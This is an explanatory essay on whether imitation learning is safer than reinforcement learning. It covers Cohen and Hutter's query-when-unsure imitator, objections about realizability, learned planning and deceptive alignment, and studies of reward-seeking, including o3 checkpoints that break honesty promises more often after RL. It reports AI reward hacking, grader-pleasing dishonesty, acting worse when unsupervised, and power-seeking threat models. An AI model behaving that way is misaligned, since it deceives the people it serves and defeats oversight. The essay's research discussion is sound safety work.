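Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that hands control to the demonstrator when it is unsure. Earlier proofs assumed that the agent could start afresh after each attempt. Theirs doesn't, because a salesperson who offends a client, for example, can't restart the relationship. The agent works as follows:

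1. It keeps a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, each with a weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts.
2. It ranks the policies by weight, and takes a policy seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these serious candidates gives, and takes the action with that probability.
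4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the agent has two serious candidate models of a clerk. In one, the clerk submits a doubtful claim 70% of the time and holds it back 30% of the time. In the other, the split is 50/50. The agent submits the claim 50% of the time, holds it back 30% of the time, and asks the clerk the remaining 20% of the time. If either model put the probability of submitting at zero, the agent would never submit the claim on its own.

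Let w be the weight that the agent gives the demonstrator's true policy at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that this policy remains a serious candidate forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the agent's probability of choosing any action by itself can't exceed the demonstrator's. They also prove that requests for help become rare:

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

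These results imply a limit on the chance of any event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The limit applies however bad the event is, so nobody has to quantify the harm.

The limits are extremely loose, though. With ten actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the true policy stays on the list with probability 99%, but the right-hand side above is about 2.4 × 10²⁰. An agent could ask for help at every step of any realistic lifetime without exceeding it. With the same numbers, the limit on the chance of a bad event falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it, written as a decimal, has more than a million zeros after the point. Recording many demonstrations first would usually help by raising w.

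In a toy simulation, the agent did far better than these limits require. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million candidate policies. Around 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation, and the agent asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The simulation met all the assumptions of the proof, but real tasks may not. The true policy must be on the list (realizability), which Cohen and colleagues accept is infeasible in many settings. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w. The limit on bad events holds only if an action has the same effect whoever takes it. The demonstrator must also be available whenever the agent queries them. Ordinary behaviour cloning makes no such queries, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

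### When the agent can't do what the person does

Christiano's main objection is about realizability, meaning whether the imitator is able to reproduce the person's behavior. *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and whose pile collapses the other 5%. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, and it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. If the robot always fails, it matches the person 5% of the time, but if it always stacks the blocks slowly, it never matches, because the person never takes that long. By many natural measures of similarity, the best copy is therefore a robot that fails every time.

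The behaviour-cloning loss also has this problem. Training can't make the fast stack any more likely, so the collapse is the only recorded behaviour it can make more likely.

In response, Christiano suggests going back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably prefer the slow stack. But the robot could then game the score, which copying was supposed to prevent.

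The objection refutes the claim that a copy never does anything its user wouldn't do. It is weaker as evidence of catastrophe, since a robot that keeps dropping blocks is mostly useless rather than dangerous. Codevilla and colleagues' driving clones also did something no demonstrator had done when they stopped at a light and never moved again, although the likely cause there was a misread cue.

### Planning without the human's limits

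David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, raised a different worry in a 2019 forum post. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a model that predicts them well will probably learn some form of planning, but it may not learn the limits people put on their planning. A person might plan only a few weeks ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit and starts to acquire resources or influence because they are useful for almost any long-term goal. Krueger was very uncertain about how much this mattered.

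Cohen and Hutter interpret this as a claim that "achieve this goal in the best way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". They reply that the rule has to fit all the data, and that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result. A model that predicts ordinary human behaviour in most contexts and perfect optimisation in a few would be more complicated. They add that an agent clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human behaviour from perfect optimisation.

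This answers the extreme version of the worry well, but milder versions less well. Recordings that end in a finished claim don't show a clerk deciding that a missing receipt isn't worth more effort. A clone could learn to search without learning when to stop, and end up looking through a colleague's mailbox. Researchers could test this by giving clones impossible tasks and checking how far they go.

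Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. For example, a clerk can read a total off a paper receipt and type it in, but an agent trained to predict what the clerk types, seeing only the screen, has to infer the total from the bank balance, the exchange rate and the usual price of the hotel. The agent's loss keeps falling as it gets better at this, even after it can infer totals much better than a clerk could.

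Cohen and Hutter answer two of Yudkowsky's arguments about where such ability could lead. The first, from 2008, is that accurate prediction requires some part of the model to choose what to think about, and that this part might seek control of the world to predict better. They reply that its choices have only ever affected the computation that produces the prediction. The simplest account of what those choices do therefore leaves out the outside world, and nothing would push the model to learn a more complicated one.

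The second argument, which Yudkowsky made in 2023, is that a model able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan worked out inside a simulation does nothing until something carries it out. That seems right for a pure imitator, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that the model has the ability. If a developer later trains the same model with RL, it can learn to use that ability to earn reward instead of to imitate people.

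They are more cautious about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model copies people during training only to pursue its own goal afterwards. The part of the model that decides whether to copy would always choose copying during training, so they expect training to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this reply depends on how the network is built.

### Careless and dishonest teachers

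An agent that faithfully copies people is only as trustworthy as the people it learned from. If some clerks pad their mileage, an agent that samples its actions will pad mileage about as often as the clerks did. Even with greedy decoding, it will keep a bad habit that most clerks share, such as ticking a declaration without reading it.

A developer can delete only the bad recordings that a reviewer recognises, and people who pad their claims try to make those claims look honest. Recording may itself reduce the problem, since people who know that software is recording them are probably more careful than usual.

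### Learning to please the grader

Moving away from imitation has its own risks. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking means taking an action that scores highly but that the designers didn't intend, such as steering a boat in circles in a racing game because circling earns points. Reward-seeking means working out what would score highly and acting on that. A reward-seeking model might refrain from faking a test result only because a grader would probably notice, so it may behave badly when it expects no supervision.

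Good behaviour can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader and the user want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one way of writing a loop and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

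(rate of the first style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the first style when users prefer it)

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they applied it to three models trained to please the grader, users or the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three.

They then tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from an RL run without safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership.

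In another test, a model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint broke its promise about as often before training on any documents as it did after training on the first set, so the first set didn't make it dishonest. The second set made it honest, apparently because it believed honesty would score well. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had an effect of its own.

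This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but it doesn't compare RL with imitation. Both checkpoints had already been through some RL, and no copy of the model got the same amount of extra training on demonstrations instead. The tests mainly cover coding, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a developer would normally add before release.

The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result.

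### What training selects for

An agent that learns which box on an expense form is compulsory can use that knowledge only on that form, while one that works out what the grader checks can use the same strategy on every task. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model based on this kind of difference, more varied RL tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominate even if it was rare at the start.

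*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several models and RL set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is awkward for developers, because variety also helped clones to ignore false cues. But the prediction is only that such strategies gain an advantage, not that every agent with varied training will become a reward-seeker.

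The imitation stage still matters, because it sets how common each behaviour is when RL begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour after SFT helps to predict its alignment-relevant behaviour after RL, although RL can change how common a behaviour is dramatically. The report gives the push towards a behaviour from each batch of attempts as

push = (learning constant) × (share of attempts with the behaviour) × (its average advantage in reward)

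If training on demonstrations from honest clerks cuts the share of attempts with forged receipts from 5% to 0.1%, the initial push towards forgery is 50 times weaker for the same advantage. The push is still towards forgery, so forgery can become more frequent again as training continues.

Developers can also penalise the agent for departing from its clone, as they did in StarCraft and Minecraft. The protection depends on the penalty's strength, λ. Suppose a receipt is lost, an honest claim scores 0, a forged one scores 1, and the clone forges 0.1% of the time. Under the formula Jacob, Wu and colleagues used for Diplomacy, the agent forges about 0.3% of the time with λ = 1, but 96% of the time with λ = 0.1.

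Most current agents combine imitation with RL, so neither the safety case for imitation nor the evidence about RL fully describes them. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on human demonstrations and another by RL, with equal computation, and then measure reward-seeking in both. Many computer-use agents also learn from demonstrations by other AI models. If RL has made the teacher a reward-seeker, a model that copies it faithfully may become one too. Cohen and Hutter's argument about what people would never do doesn't apply to that model.
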